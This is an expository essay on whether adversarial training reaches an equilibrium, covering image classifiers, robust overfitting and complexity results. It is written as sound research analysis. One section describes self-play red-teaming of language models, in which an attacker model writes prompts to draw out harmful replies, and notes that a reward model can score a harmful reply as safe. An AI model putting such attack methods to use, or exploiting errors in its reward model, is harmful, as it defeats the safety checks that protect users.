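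Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures on CIFAR-10, with up to four networks, and gained only a little more than 1 percentage point in accuracy under attack. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. The methods and attacks differ, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both results mean that a network that no update can improve may be worse than a mixture.

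Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, find an equilibrium in a different game, where the classifier is fixed. The attacker and the defender each add a change of limited ℓ2 length to the input, and the defender must use the same change, or draw its change from the same distribution, for every input. They assume that the decision boundary is straight near the data, and they score the game by whether a linear approximation of the classifier changes its label.

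With a linear score, the effects of the attacker's and defender's changes add up, so the attacker's best move is to push straight against the score's gradient, whatever the defender does. The defender's best reply is a change that protects the largest share of inputs from that push. Pal and Vidal choose at random among the best changes, which is a form of randomised smoothing, but always using the same one works equally well.

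They tested the pair on two-class tasks from MNIST. The equilibrium attack reduced what they call approximate accuracy to 53.3% without the defence and 71.2% with it. A multi-step attack reduced it less, to 71.9% without the defence and 94.0% with it. These figures fit the theory, but the parameters never change in this game. The equilibrium exists because one attack is best against every defence, which is the opposite of the first premise.

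### Giving the attacker a different goal

All these theorems assume that the trainer minimizes the same loss that the attacker maximizes. Cevher, Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and others argue in the paper behind Cevher's Warwick talk that the two should have different objectives. The trainer's goal is a low error rate. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never below the 0-1 error, so a trainer who lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. But an attacker who raises that bound may not cause any errors.

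Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two alterations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The classifier's answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first alteration, even though only the second causes an error.

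This can't happen with two classes. The answer is then wrong exactly when the probability of the correct class falls below one half, so if any alteration causes an error, the one with the highest loss does. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the two-class analysis by Ledda and colleagues, but it does apply to the ten-class networks on which they look for underconfidence.

Cevher and his coauthors propose an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), which gives the attacker a new objective: to maximize the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one. A positive margin means the classifier has made an error. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the alteration with the largest margin. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy on the input with that alteration.

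The game is no longer zero-sum, so the max-min inequality and the no-gap theorems don't directly apply. Danskin's theorem doesn't either, because the attack no longer maximises the loss whose gradient the trainer computes. When we claim that no update helps, we now have to specify which objective we mean.

The authors trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and compared the best version saved during training with the final one. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of ordinary adversarial training.

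| Training method | Unaltered images, best version | Under attack, best version | Under attack, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The best versions performed about equally well under attack, but only the BETA networks kept their robustness to the end of training. The paper concludes that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. The experiment supports this for one architecture and one data set, but it doesn't rule out that BETA prevents overfitting in some other way, such as by varying the attacks more.

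When used to test trained models, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, on nine leading networks, and it used fewer steps. An existing attack that also targets one class at a time did at least as well as BETA on all nine.

Even if the attacker's objective is changed, the trainer's loss can still be a problem. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result that some commonly used surrogate losses aren't adversarially consistent, meaning that a classifier can approach the lowest worst-case loss without approaching the lowest error rate under attack. On the three-point data, for example, a classifier could give B a score of 0.01 near −1 and 1, and −0.01 near 0. The attacker can make it wrong on every input, yet its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. The constant classifier is wrong on only half the inputs. So a network whose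 worst-case loss is close to the minimum may still have a lot of robust accuracy to gain.

### Safety guarantees for language models

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models, with prompts in place of altered images. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the defender answers them. In their theoretical game, a separate reward model gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower.

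They prove that if the two strategies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores exactly zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt led to a score below this average, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the pair wouldn't be an equilibrium.

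The second step extends the guarantee to prompts that never came up in training. It requires an attacker that can find any prompt that works. If the defender's replies are random, the guarantee covers only their average score, so good replies could offset an occasional bad one. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful reply can count as safe if the reward model scores it wrongly.

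An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind. If neither side can gain more than 0.05 by changing its strategy, the defender's average score is at least −0.05 and its score on any one prompt is at least −0.1. But confirming that the attacker can't gain more than 0.05 requires ruling out every prompt that would gain it more, which is the original problem.

An image classifier can also fall back on giving both classes a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693 on every input. By the same argument, the average worst-case loss at equilibrium is at most 0.693. The loss on an individual input can be higher, because the attacker can't choose which photograph comes next. In the earlier example with one A and two Bs, the average loss is 0.637 but the loss on the A is 1.099. A guarantee for each input, like the one Ledda and colleagues claim, needs a different argument.

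The game that Liu and colleagues use in training also differs from the one in the theorem. It penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, and adds rewards for the format of the output and for attacks that keep the intent of the original prompt. These extra rewards don't cancel between the players, so the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and present the theorem as a motivation for training both sides together.

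The experiments covered five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When trained against a fixed defender, the attacker settled into a few repeated patterns. Training it against a changing defender made its attacks 17.8% more diverse. Across 14 safety benchmarks, the method reduced attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. Some attacks still succeeded even in the best case, so the defender hadn't reached the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

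## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The third premise is that training reaches parameters that no update can improve, and stays there. Ledda and colleagues assert this without a proof or a citation. Existence theorems from game theory don't prove it, because a game can have an equilibrium that the players never reach. Whether training reaches one depends largely on how far the trainer moves the parameters before the attacker responds.

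### Full answers and small steps

In the two-attack example, darkening causes a loss of 2 − θ and brightening causes a loss of 1 + 2θ. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where it is 5/3. Suppose the trainer and the attacker each make the best response to the other's last move. At θ = 0, the attacker darkens, for a loss of 2. The trainer responds with θ = 1, and the attacker switches to brightening, which raises the loss to 3. The trainer then returns to θ = 0, and the attacker goes back to darkening.

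Game theorists call this procedure alternating best response. Here it cycles forever, with a worst-case loss of 2, then 3, then 2 again. A trainer who measured only the loss on the current attacks would think every round had gone well, since that loss falls to 1 each time.

If the trainer takes a single gradient step per attack, with a learning rate of 0.01, darkening raises θ by 0.01 and brightening lowers it by 0.02. Starting from 0, θ climbs to 0.34 and then cycles through 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34. It never stops changing, but the worst-case loss stays between 1.67 and 1.68.

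On each lap the attacker darkens twice and brightens once. No single round is an equilibrium, but over a whole lap the attacker uses the two attacks in the same proportions, 2/3 and 1/3, as in its random mix at the Nash equilibrium.

### Weights that change sign at every round

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training can also fail to converge in a simple classification problem when the trainer and attacker take turns responding optimally to each other. The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is negative. The trainer minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero when the correct class wins by a margin of at least 1, and rises linearly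 as the margin falls below 1. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget).

Each feature has an average of μ in class A and −μ in class B, and the features are independent within each class. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if μ is within ε of zero, which lets the attacker cancel or reverse the difference between the classes.

Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the weight on this feature is positive, the attacker does the most harm by lowering the feature by 0.02 on A inputs and raising it by 0.02 on B inputs. The class averages become −0.01 for A and 0.01 for B, so their signs are reversed and the trainer's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shifts, and the averages become 0.03 and −0.03. The gap between them is now three times its true size, so the trainer makes the weight positive again.

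Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. A weight that crosses zero moves by at least its own size, so the classifier can converge only if these weights shrink to zero. They show that the weights don't do so for one family of data sets, which resemble the data in Tramèr and Boneh's proof and have one strong feature and many weak ones. The theorem requires a perturbation budget of more than twice the weak features' averages, bounded variances, enough weak features, and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

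### The equilibrium that alternating training misses

This game does have a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier gives the non-robust features zero weight. A weight of size |w| on such a feature raises the correct class's margin by μ|w| on average, but the attacker can lower it by ε|w|. When ε is larger than μ, using the feature lowers the average margin under attack, so a trainer who accounts for the attack leaves it out.

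Surprisingly, the equilibrium attack doesn't push the non-robust features as far as the budget allows. Once the weight on a feature is zero, moving that feature doesn't change the classifier's output, so the attacker does equally well with any change to it. But the trainer would gain from a positive weight if the attacker left the feature alone, and from a negative weight if the attacker pushed it by the full 0.02. Lowering the feature by exactly 0.01 on A inputs and raising it by 0.01 on B inputs brings both averages to zero, so the trainer has no reason to use it. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, although the attacks can differ.

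An attack search wouldn't produce this alteration against a classifier that still used the feature, because changing the feature by the full 0.02 causes more loss. But training with small steps produces it on average. Suppose the weight is close to zero, the correct class's margin is below 1 on every input, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. A gradient step with learning rate η then lowers a positive weight by 0.01η and raises a negative weight by 0.03η. To stay near zero, the weight must be positive for three rounds for every round it is negative. Over those four rounds, the attacker lowers the feature on A inputs by 0.02 three times and raises it by 0.02 once, for an average reduction of 0.01, which is the equilibrium attack.

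The same thing happens in more general games. Balcan and colleagues cite results from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function each round. For suitable learning rules, average payoffs in zero-sum games approach those of a Nash equilibrium, but the players' actual choices may keep cycling.

### What happened in the experiments

Balcan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with one strong feature, which is right 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features. Each weak feature averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their sum averages 20 for one class and −20 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it identifies the class almost perfectly when there is no attack. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can shift the sum by 40, which is enough to move it from one class's average to the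 other's.

They compared alternating training with a method they call optimal adversarial training. The worst attack on a linear classifier can be written as a formula, and the second method puts this formula directly into the loss. Training then becomes an ordinary minimisation problem in which the attack changes at the same time as the weights.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy |
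|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 100% | 0% |
| Exact worst case | 70% | 70% |

The weights kept fluctuating under alternating training. The exact method put much less weight on the weak features and ended up with the accuracy of the strong feature alone. (The budget here is exactly twice the weak features' averages, so the experiment sits at the edge of the theorem's condition, not inside it.)

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones on MNIST, with five gradient steps per round. At a budget of 64/255, the exact method had a robust accuracy of about 80% after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating training, and its weights moved about a third as much from round to round. At 96/255, the accuracies were around 50% and 0%. At 128/255, both methods scored zero, as expected when the attacker can turn almost any image uniform grey.

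With one gradient step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, the robust accuracy of alternating training was 10% lower with two steps and almost 20% lower with three. Balcan and colleagues call the similarity at one step surprising, but it has a simple explanation for a linear classifier. The worst attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so holding the attack fixed while computing one gradient doesn't change that gradient, and the two methods take the same step.

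Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues described it also updates the parameters once per attack. The non-convergence theorem is therefore a concern for training that reuses each attack for many updates or takes very large steps. It gives little reason to think that the usual procedure swings between extremes.

### Proofs of convergence for very wide networks

Neural networks are harder to analyse than linear classifiers, but *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training works if the network is wide enough, meaning that each layer has enough units.

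A very wide network needs only tiny changes to its parameters to fit its training data. Within that small range, its output is almost linear in the parameters, so with a loss like cross-entropy each round is nearly a convex problem. Gao and colleagues treat the attacker as the opponent in an online learning problem. On convex losses, small gradient steps do almost as well on average as the best fixed parameter setting would have done against the same attacks. No setting's loss on those attacks can exceed its worst-case loss, so the trainer's average loss on them can't be much above the lowest worst-case loss available near the starting point.

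The two-attack example behaves this way. Over the cycle through 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, the average loss is 1.677, just above the minimum of 1.667.

The convergence guarantee covers only the best round of training, which may not be the last, so the parameters could reach a good setting and then leave it. It also bounds the loss only under the attack used in training. That attack can be any procedure, even one that leaves every input unaltered, in which case the theorem guarantees only a low ordinary loss. The loss under a stronger attack can be much higher, as with Mądry and colleagues' network that resisted single-step attacks but not a 20-step one.

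The widths are also very large. For deep networks, the sufficient width grows with the seventh power of the inverse of the permitted error, so halving that error multiplies the width by 128. The width also grows with the sixteenth power of the depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. The proof holds at these widths, but smaller networks may converge for reasons it doesn't capture.

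Gao and colleagues also show that the lowest worst-case loss is itself close to zero for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, provided that the class of functions associated with such networks contains a robust classifier. The required width can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that a polynomial width is enough for networks with ReLU activations, under what they call natural assumptions.

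Gao and colleagues assume throughout that inputs with different labels never have overlapping neighbourhoods, and this is the most important assumption for the equilibrium claim. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the inputs that Ledda and colleagues study, which can carry either label. Where it applies and the loss approaches zero, training can fix nearly all the network's weaknesses on the training data together. This is a good outcome, but not a balance between repairs and new weaknesses.

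### Settling as a pattern

A weaker kind of convergence may describe real training better. *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021) approximates training by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with random disturbances. The disturbances represent the random choice of training inputs for each update.

They prove that the probability distribution of the parameters approaches a single limit exponentially fast. If thousands of copies of the same network were trained, the share of copies in each region of the parameter space would eventually stop changing, although every copy would keep moving. Similarly, in the earlier example, θ keeps circling 1/3 after the pattern of its motion has settled.

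The proof requires that the parameters drift at a limited rate and are pulled back when they become very large. A penalty on large weights can pull them back. Gu and Guo also replace the attacker's fixed budget with a penalty, and their algorithm applies the same alteration to every input in a batch, whereas the usual method searches for a separate alteration for each input.

Their two main results also leave a gap, because the bound on the approximation error holds over a fixed stretch of training, while the convergence theorem concerns the long run. Together, the results make it plausible that training settles into a stable distribution, but they don't prove it for the discrete steps a trainer takes. Even if they did, a network drawn from that distribution could still have room to improve.

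### Why a general guarantee is unlikely

Results from computational complexity suggest that no one could prove that training always finds an equilibrium in a reasonable time, at least for arbitrary loss functions. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers pairs of choices from which neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by changing its own choice slightly. In the terms used earlier, these are approximate local Nash equilibria.

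Such pairs always exist if the function is smooth and the permitted moves are small enough for the chosen tolerance, but finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. The model problem for this class involves a huge graph in which every point has at most one arrow in and one out. From a point with no arrow in, the arrows must lead to an end, but the path may be exponentially long, and no known shortcut always works. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary finite game is a problem of the same kind.

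Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. Suppose an algorithm can only query the function's value and gradient at points it chooses, as gradient-based training does. For some functions, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even when the required precision and the steepness of the function grow only polynomially. By contrast, for minimisation without an opponent, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1 over the tolerance.

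Training with two players can cycle because they have no common measure of progress. Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers a smooth function every time, so it can't return to where it started. With two players, one can undo this progress by raising what the other has just lowered.

For several years it was unclear whether this result applied to adversarial training. The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues used limits that tied the two players' choices together, so that one player's move restricted what the other could do. In adversarial training, the attacker has the same budget whatever the parameters are. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has independent limits, even if every variable ranges from 0 to 1. Their proof builds a game out of two hard problems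 so that any equilibrium solves at least one of them.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every smooth function, assuming PPAD is as hard as people believe, but the loss of a particular network may be much easier to handle. Very wide networks seem to be an example, since their losses are nearly convex in the parameters.

The hardness results also concern a somewhat different target from the second premise, which fits a local minimum of the worst-case loss better than a local Nash equilibrium. A trainer who could always find every worst attack would be minimising a function with corners, where following a single attack's gradient can raise the worst-case loss. In practice the trainer has only the attacks that a short search finds. Training may still reach the kind of point that Ledda and colleagues need, but the hardness results show that its success would have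 to come from special features of networks and data, which nobody has fully identified.

### Flat curves without an equilibrium

The loss curve, which people often use to judge whether training has finished, can flatten simply because the trainer has stopped moving the parameters very far. In the two-attack example, if training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 that halves after every step, the steps are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and θ approaches 0.2. The worst-case loss levels off at 1.8, but darkening is the only active attack there, so raising θ further would still lower the loss.

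Conversely, parameters can keep moving while the loss curve looks flat. When the threshold classifier multiplies its score by w and the budget is 0.5, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−w/2)), which has no minimum, so w never converges. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent brings w to about 11 after 1,000 steps and about 16 after 10,000. Over those last 9,000 steps the loss falls by less than 0.004, which would look like convergence on a normal plot.

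Training can also look settled because the steps are too large. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, θ in the two-attack example keeps moving among 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the worst-case loss stays between 1.7 and 1.8. Cutting the rate to 0.01 soon lowers the loss to between 1.67 and 1.68. The earlier plateau depended on the step size, and smaller updates would have lowered the loss further.

### When robustness peaks and then declines

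On real images, robustness often gets worse towards the end of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 8/255 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The share of test images misclassified under attack fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on altered training images kept falling.

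They found the same pattern, which they named robust overfitting, on other image datasets. The table gives the error rate on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data | Budget | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Under an ℓ2 budget of 76/255, the error on ImageNet rose from 63.0% to 94.8%. In ordinary training, by contrast, the test error usually keeps falling or stays level as training continues.

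If robustness means performance on new images, robust overfitting is direct evidence against the third premise. The CIFAR-10 network was 8.2 points better at an earlier parameter setting than at its final one, and returning to that setting is a parameter update that makes the classifier more robust. If robustness means the worst-case loss on the training images, the premise also fails because that loss was still falling, so the final network was not at an equilibrium under either definition.

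The effect is large enough that final results can be misleading. When Rice and colleagues kept the best version of a network from ordinary adversarial training, it did as well as the published TRADES result, an error rate of 43.4% that also came from an early version of the network. When they ran TRADES themselves, the error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% by the end of training.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't help. The curves were smoother but still turned upwards, and the best results were worse than those from a sudden cut. Changing the size of the network, penalizing large weights and varying the training images in the usual ways didn't remove the problem either. Adding unlabelled images was the only change that sometimes beat stopping early, but the results then varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

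### A lost balance or a wrong objective

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains robust overfitting as an imbalance in the game between the trainer and the attacker. While the learning rate stays constant, the two can balance each other, and robustness stays about the same. Cutting the rate lets the trainer fit the current attacks more closely, and the attacker is then too weak to stop the trainer from memorising non-robust features, which help on the training images but fail under attack on new ones. The paper reports that restoring the balance, by changing what the trainer or the attacker can do, greatly reduces the overfitting.

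This balance is not the equilibrium that Ledda and colleagues need, because it depends on the learning rate as well as on the parameters. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, robustness on test images improved sharply just after the learning rate cut and then got worse. That improvement couldn't have happened if training had already reached a point where no update helps. A level stretch in the middle of training is more like θ circling 1/3 at a distance, except that smaller steps also make memorisation easier.

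Cevher and his coauthors attribute overfitting to the attacker's objective instead. Their BETA networks kept their robustness after the learning rate fell, so the lower rate alone doesn't seem enough to cause overfitting. But BETA may simply be a strong enough attacker that the trainer doesn't overpower it, which would also fit the other explanation. Gradually weakening BETA without changing its objective could help distinguish the two explanations.

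A network can fit the altered training images very closely and still be robust on new ones. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that large networks have infinitely many parameter settings that achieve this, if the classes are well separated, the data are of good quality and the perturbation budget is suitable. They also find that some gap between robustness on training data and on new data is inevitable. Their proof constructs these settings directly, so it doesn't show whether training would find one.

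### More data and larger networks

Training may stop improving a classifier because it has exhausted the data or the network's capacity. Gao and colleagues prove that robustness requires more capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. To robustly fit any labelling of n separated d-dimensional inputs, a family needs a VC dimension of at least order n × d. Without attacks, order n log n is enough. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 150 million, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

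Leaderboard results also show that larger networks are more robust. The comparison by Cevher and his coauthors includes pairs of wide residual networks from the same research groups, tested with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. A 2023 method reached a robust accuracy of 67.31% with a 28-layer network and 70.69% with a wider 70-layer one. A 2021 method reached 63.44% and 66.11%. In both cases, the smaller network could have been at a good equilibrium and still scored about three points below the larger one.

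Additional data also seem to matter. Of the 23 robust models that Ledda and colleagues examined, only two used the original training images alone. Many of the others used augmented images or artificial ones from a generative model. None of the models is newer than 2023, so their results show past progress rather than an upper limit.

Cevher and his coauthors describe a plateau in robustness on popular leaderboards in recent years. Leaderboards compare networks with different architectures, data and training methods, so the plateau can't show that any one network has reached an equilibrium. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines whether robustness has a ceiling, using an evaluation with people and scaling laws, which relate performance to quantities such as the amount of computation. The human evaluation matters because some altered images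 may no longer show their original subject clearly. If people can't recognise the subject either, the remaining errors on those images are a problem with the test, and neither more data nor a larger network will remove them.

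## The bound on the attacker's loss for a target class

According to the fourth premise, if training settles, the attacker's effect on each class has an upper bound. Ledda and colleagues describe the equilibrium with two lemmas about an input that can carry either of two labels, such as a handwritten character that is sometimes a 5 and sometimes an S. The lemmas give the best probability for the classifier to output, first without an attack and then with one.

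### The best output without an attacker

The input has label A with probability z and label B with probability 1 − z. If the classifier gives A a probability of α, its average cross-entropy loss on this input is

−z ln α − (1 − z) ln(1 − α)

The slope of this loss is −z/α + (1 − z)/(1 − α), which is zero only at α = z. So the best classifier outputs the true label probability, which is Lemma IV.1. If 70% of identical characters are 5s, the best output is 0.7. The loss is then 0.611, which is the entropy of the label:

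H(z) = −z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1 − z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is. It is zero when z is 0 or 1 and highest, at ln 2, when z is one half.

To extend this from one input to a whole data set, Ledda and colleagues group identical inputs and minimise the loss in each group separately. This works if the classifier is flexible enough to give each input its own output. Each input must also occur often enough for its labels to appear in their true proportions, so they assume a very large data set. This is a big assumption for images, because there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10 images and practically every image in a real training set occurs once, with one label.

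### The best output under attack

An attacker who faces an A lowers the probability of A by the attack strength β_A, from α to α − β_A. An attacker who faces a B lowers the probability of B by the attack strength β_B, from 1 − α to 1 − α − β_B.

Ledda and colleagues define attack strength as the length of the change in the classifier's output, divided by √2. With two classes, lowering A by 0.1 raises B by 0.1. The length of that change is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.1 × √2, and dividing by √2 gives back 0.1. (Their printed formula uses the probability of one class alone, for which the division isn't needed, but their proof uses the plain drop in probability.)

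They then simplify by using the larger of the two strengths, β, for both labels. The loss becomes

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

If β stays constant while α changes, the slope is zero when

z/(α − β) = (1 − z)/(1 − α − β)

Solving for α gives Lemma IV.2:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The loss is convex in α, so this is its minimum, provided that z lies strictly between 0 and 1 and β is below 1/2.

Ledda and colleagues stop at this formula, but substituting it back also gives the probabilities after the attack. The probability of A falls to z(1 − 2β) on inputs labelled A, and the probability of B falls to (1 − z)(1 − 2β) on inputs labelled B. The average loss is

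H(z) − ln(1 − 2β)

Before the attack, the two probabilities add up to 1. The attacker can lower either one by β, which leaves 1 − 2β for the classifier to divide between the labels. The best division is in the proportion z to 1 − z, as it was without an attacker.

Take z = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The best output is 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.66.

| α | A after attack | B after attack | Loss on label A | Loss on label B | Average loss |
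|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.654 | 1.273 | 0.840 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.580 | 1.427 | 0.834 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.511 | 1.609 | 0.840 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.357 | 2.303 | 0.940 |

At α = 0.66, the two labels have equal and opposite effects on the output. Raising the output lowers label A's share of the average loss at a rate of 0.7/0.56 = 1.25 and raises label B's share at a rate of 0.3/0.24 = 1.25. An increase of 0.01 would lower A's share by about 0.0125 and raise B's share by the same amount.

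This is the most exact version of the second premise that the derivation provides. In every row of the table, any change to α helps one label and harms the other, but the harm cancels the gain only at 0.66. The trade-off would remain with β = 0, where the lemma reduces to the ordinary one.

### A ceiling for each label

At the best output, the highest loss the attacker can cause is

−ln z − ln(1 − 2β) on label A, and −ln(1 − z) − ln(1 − 2β) on label B

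In the example these are 0.580 and 1.427. Without an attacker they would be 0.357 and 1.204, so the attack adds 0.223 to each. The added loss is −ln(1 − 2β), which doesn't depend on z.

The bound on the loss can be very high for a rare label. When z = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the loss on label A is at most 0.233, but the loss on label B can reach 4.828. Most of this loss occurs even without an attack, because a classifier that gives B its true probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.605 whenever B occurs.

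A ceiling on the loss doesn't necessarily prevent errors. With two classes, the classifier gets an A right only if A's probability stays above 1/2, so it needs z(1 − 2β) > 1/2, or

β < 1/2 − 1/(4z)

The attack strength must be below about 0.083 for z = 0.6, 0.143 for z = 0.7 and 0.247 for z = 0.99. This limit never exceeds 0.25. At α = 0.66 the classifier outputs A even without an attack, so it already misclassifies the Bs.

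Just beyond the limit, the output that minimizes the loss no longer minimizes the number of errors. At β = 0.15 the lemma gives α = 0.64, and the attack lowers A to 0.49, so every answer under attack is wrong. An output of 0.66 would keep A at 0.51 and classify 70% of the inputs correctly, while increasing the loss by only 0.002.

### The two meanings of "target class"

In their equilibrium claim, Ledda and colleagues use "target" for the class whose probability the attacker pushes down. Earlier in the paper, they use it in the more common sense, for the label the attacker wants as the output.

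With two classes, lowering A's probability by 0.1 is the same as raising B's by 0.1. With three classes, the probability taken from the correct class can go to either of the others. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.35 and 0.20, and an attack lowers the correct class by 0.08, to 0.37. If the whole 0.08 goes to the second class, that class rises to 0.43 and the classifier makes a mistake. If it goes to the third class, that class rises to 0.28 and the classifier is still right, even though the attack strength and the loss are the same in both cases.

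With ten classes, limiting how far the attacker can lower the probability of the correct class doesn't limit how far the attacker can raise that of a particular wrong class, except that the increase can't exceed the total taken from all the other classes. The classifier is certainly right if the correct class's probability stays above 1/2, and certainly wrong if it falls below 1/10. In between, whether it is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

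The formula also becomes more restrictive as the number of labels grows. If an input has K possible labels and the attacker has the same strength β against each, the probability of a label under attack is its true probability times 1 − Kβ. The strength must therefore be below 0.5 for two labels and below 0.1 for ten, because at those limits the attacks would take away all the probability the classifier has to distribute.

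### What happens if the attack strength can change

The algebra is correct, but it relies on assumptions that Ledda and colleagues don't test. The checks in the rest of this section are small calculations on the lemma itself and on toy classifiers, and do not come from their paper.

The first problem is that β depends on the classifier's parameters as well as on the attacker, because it is the difference between the classifier's outputs before and after the attack. By definition, the probability of A after the attack is α − β. The harm the attacker did therefore follows directly from α and β, and the bound only expresses that harm as a loss.

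This undermines the "therefore" in the fourth premise. The lemma gives the loss at the balance point for a given β, but it doesn't limit β. The added loss is 0.223 when β is 0.1, 0.693 when it is 0.25 and 3.912 when it is 0.49, and it grows without limit as β approaches 0.5. The ceiling adds new information only if we can find β, or an upper limit on it, in some other way.

When β is measured on a trained network, the calculated ceiling may be too low, because an attack search can miss the worst alteration and so underestimate the attack's strength. If the true strength in the example is 0.1 but the search finds only 0.05, the calculated ceiling for label A is 0.462, although the attacker can cause a loss of 0.580.

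The second problem is more serious, because holding β fixed can give the wrong α. The earlier threshold classifier assigns label A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is x − θ. Suppose its only input has label A 70% of the time, the attacker's budget is 0.5, and the trainer can change only θ. The attacker can shift the score by 0.5 in either direction, whatever θ is.

The worst-case loss is lowest at an output of α = 0.749, although the lemma suggests an output below 0.7. The loss is 0.841 at α = 0.749, compared with 0.848 at α = 0.7 and 0.861 at α = 0.66. Adversarial training makes this classifier more confident than ordinary training would.

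This happens because the curve that turns scores into probabilities is steepest in the middle, so a score shift of 0.5 changes the probability most when α is near one half and less as α moves away. Raising α from 0.66 to 0.749 therefore weakens both attacks, from 0.119 to 0.105 against A and from 0.102 to 0.082 against B. The lemma leaves out this benefit because it keeps β constant. Even if we use the strengths measured at the true optimum and let them differ between the labels, the formula gives 0.674.

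A more flexible classifier can do much better than either. If no other input lies nearby, it can give A a probability of 0.7 everywhere within the attacker's budget. No alteration then changes the output, so β is zero and the loss falls to 0.611. Compared with the lemma's solution, this update lowers the loss on label A from 0.580 to 0.357 and the loss on label B from 1.427 to 1.204, without creating a new weakness. The balance at 0.66 rules out only improvements that change α and leave β fixed.

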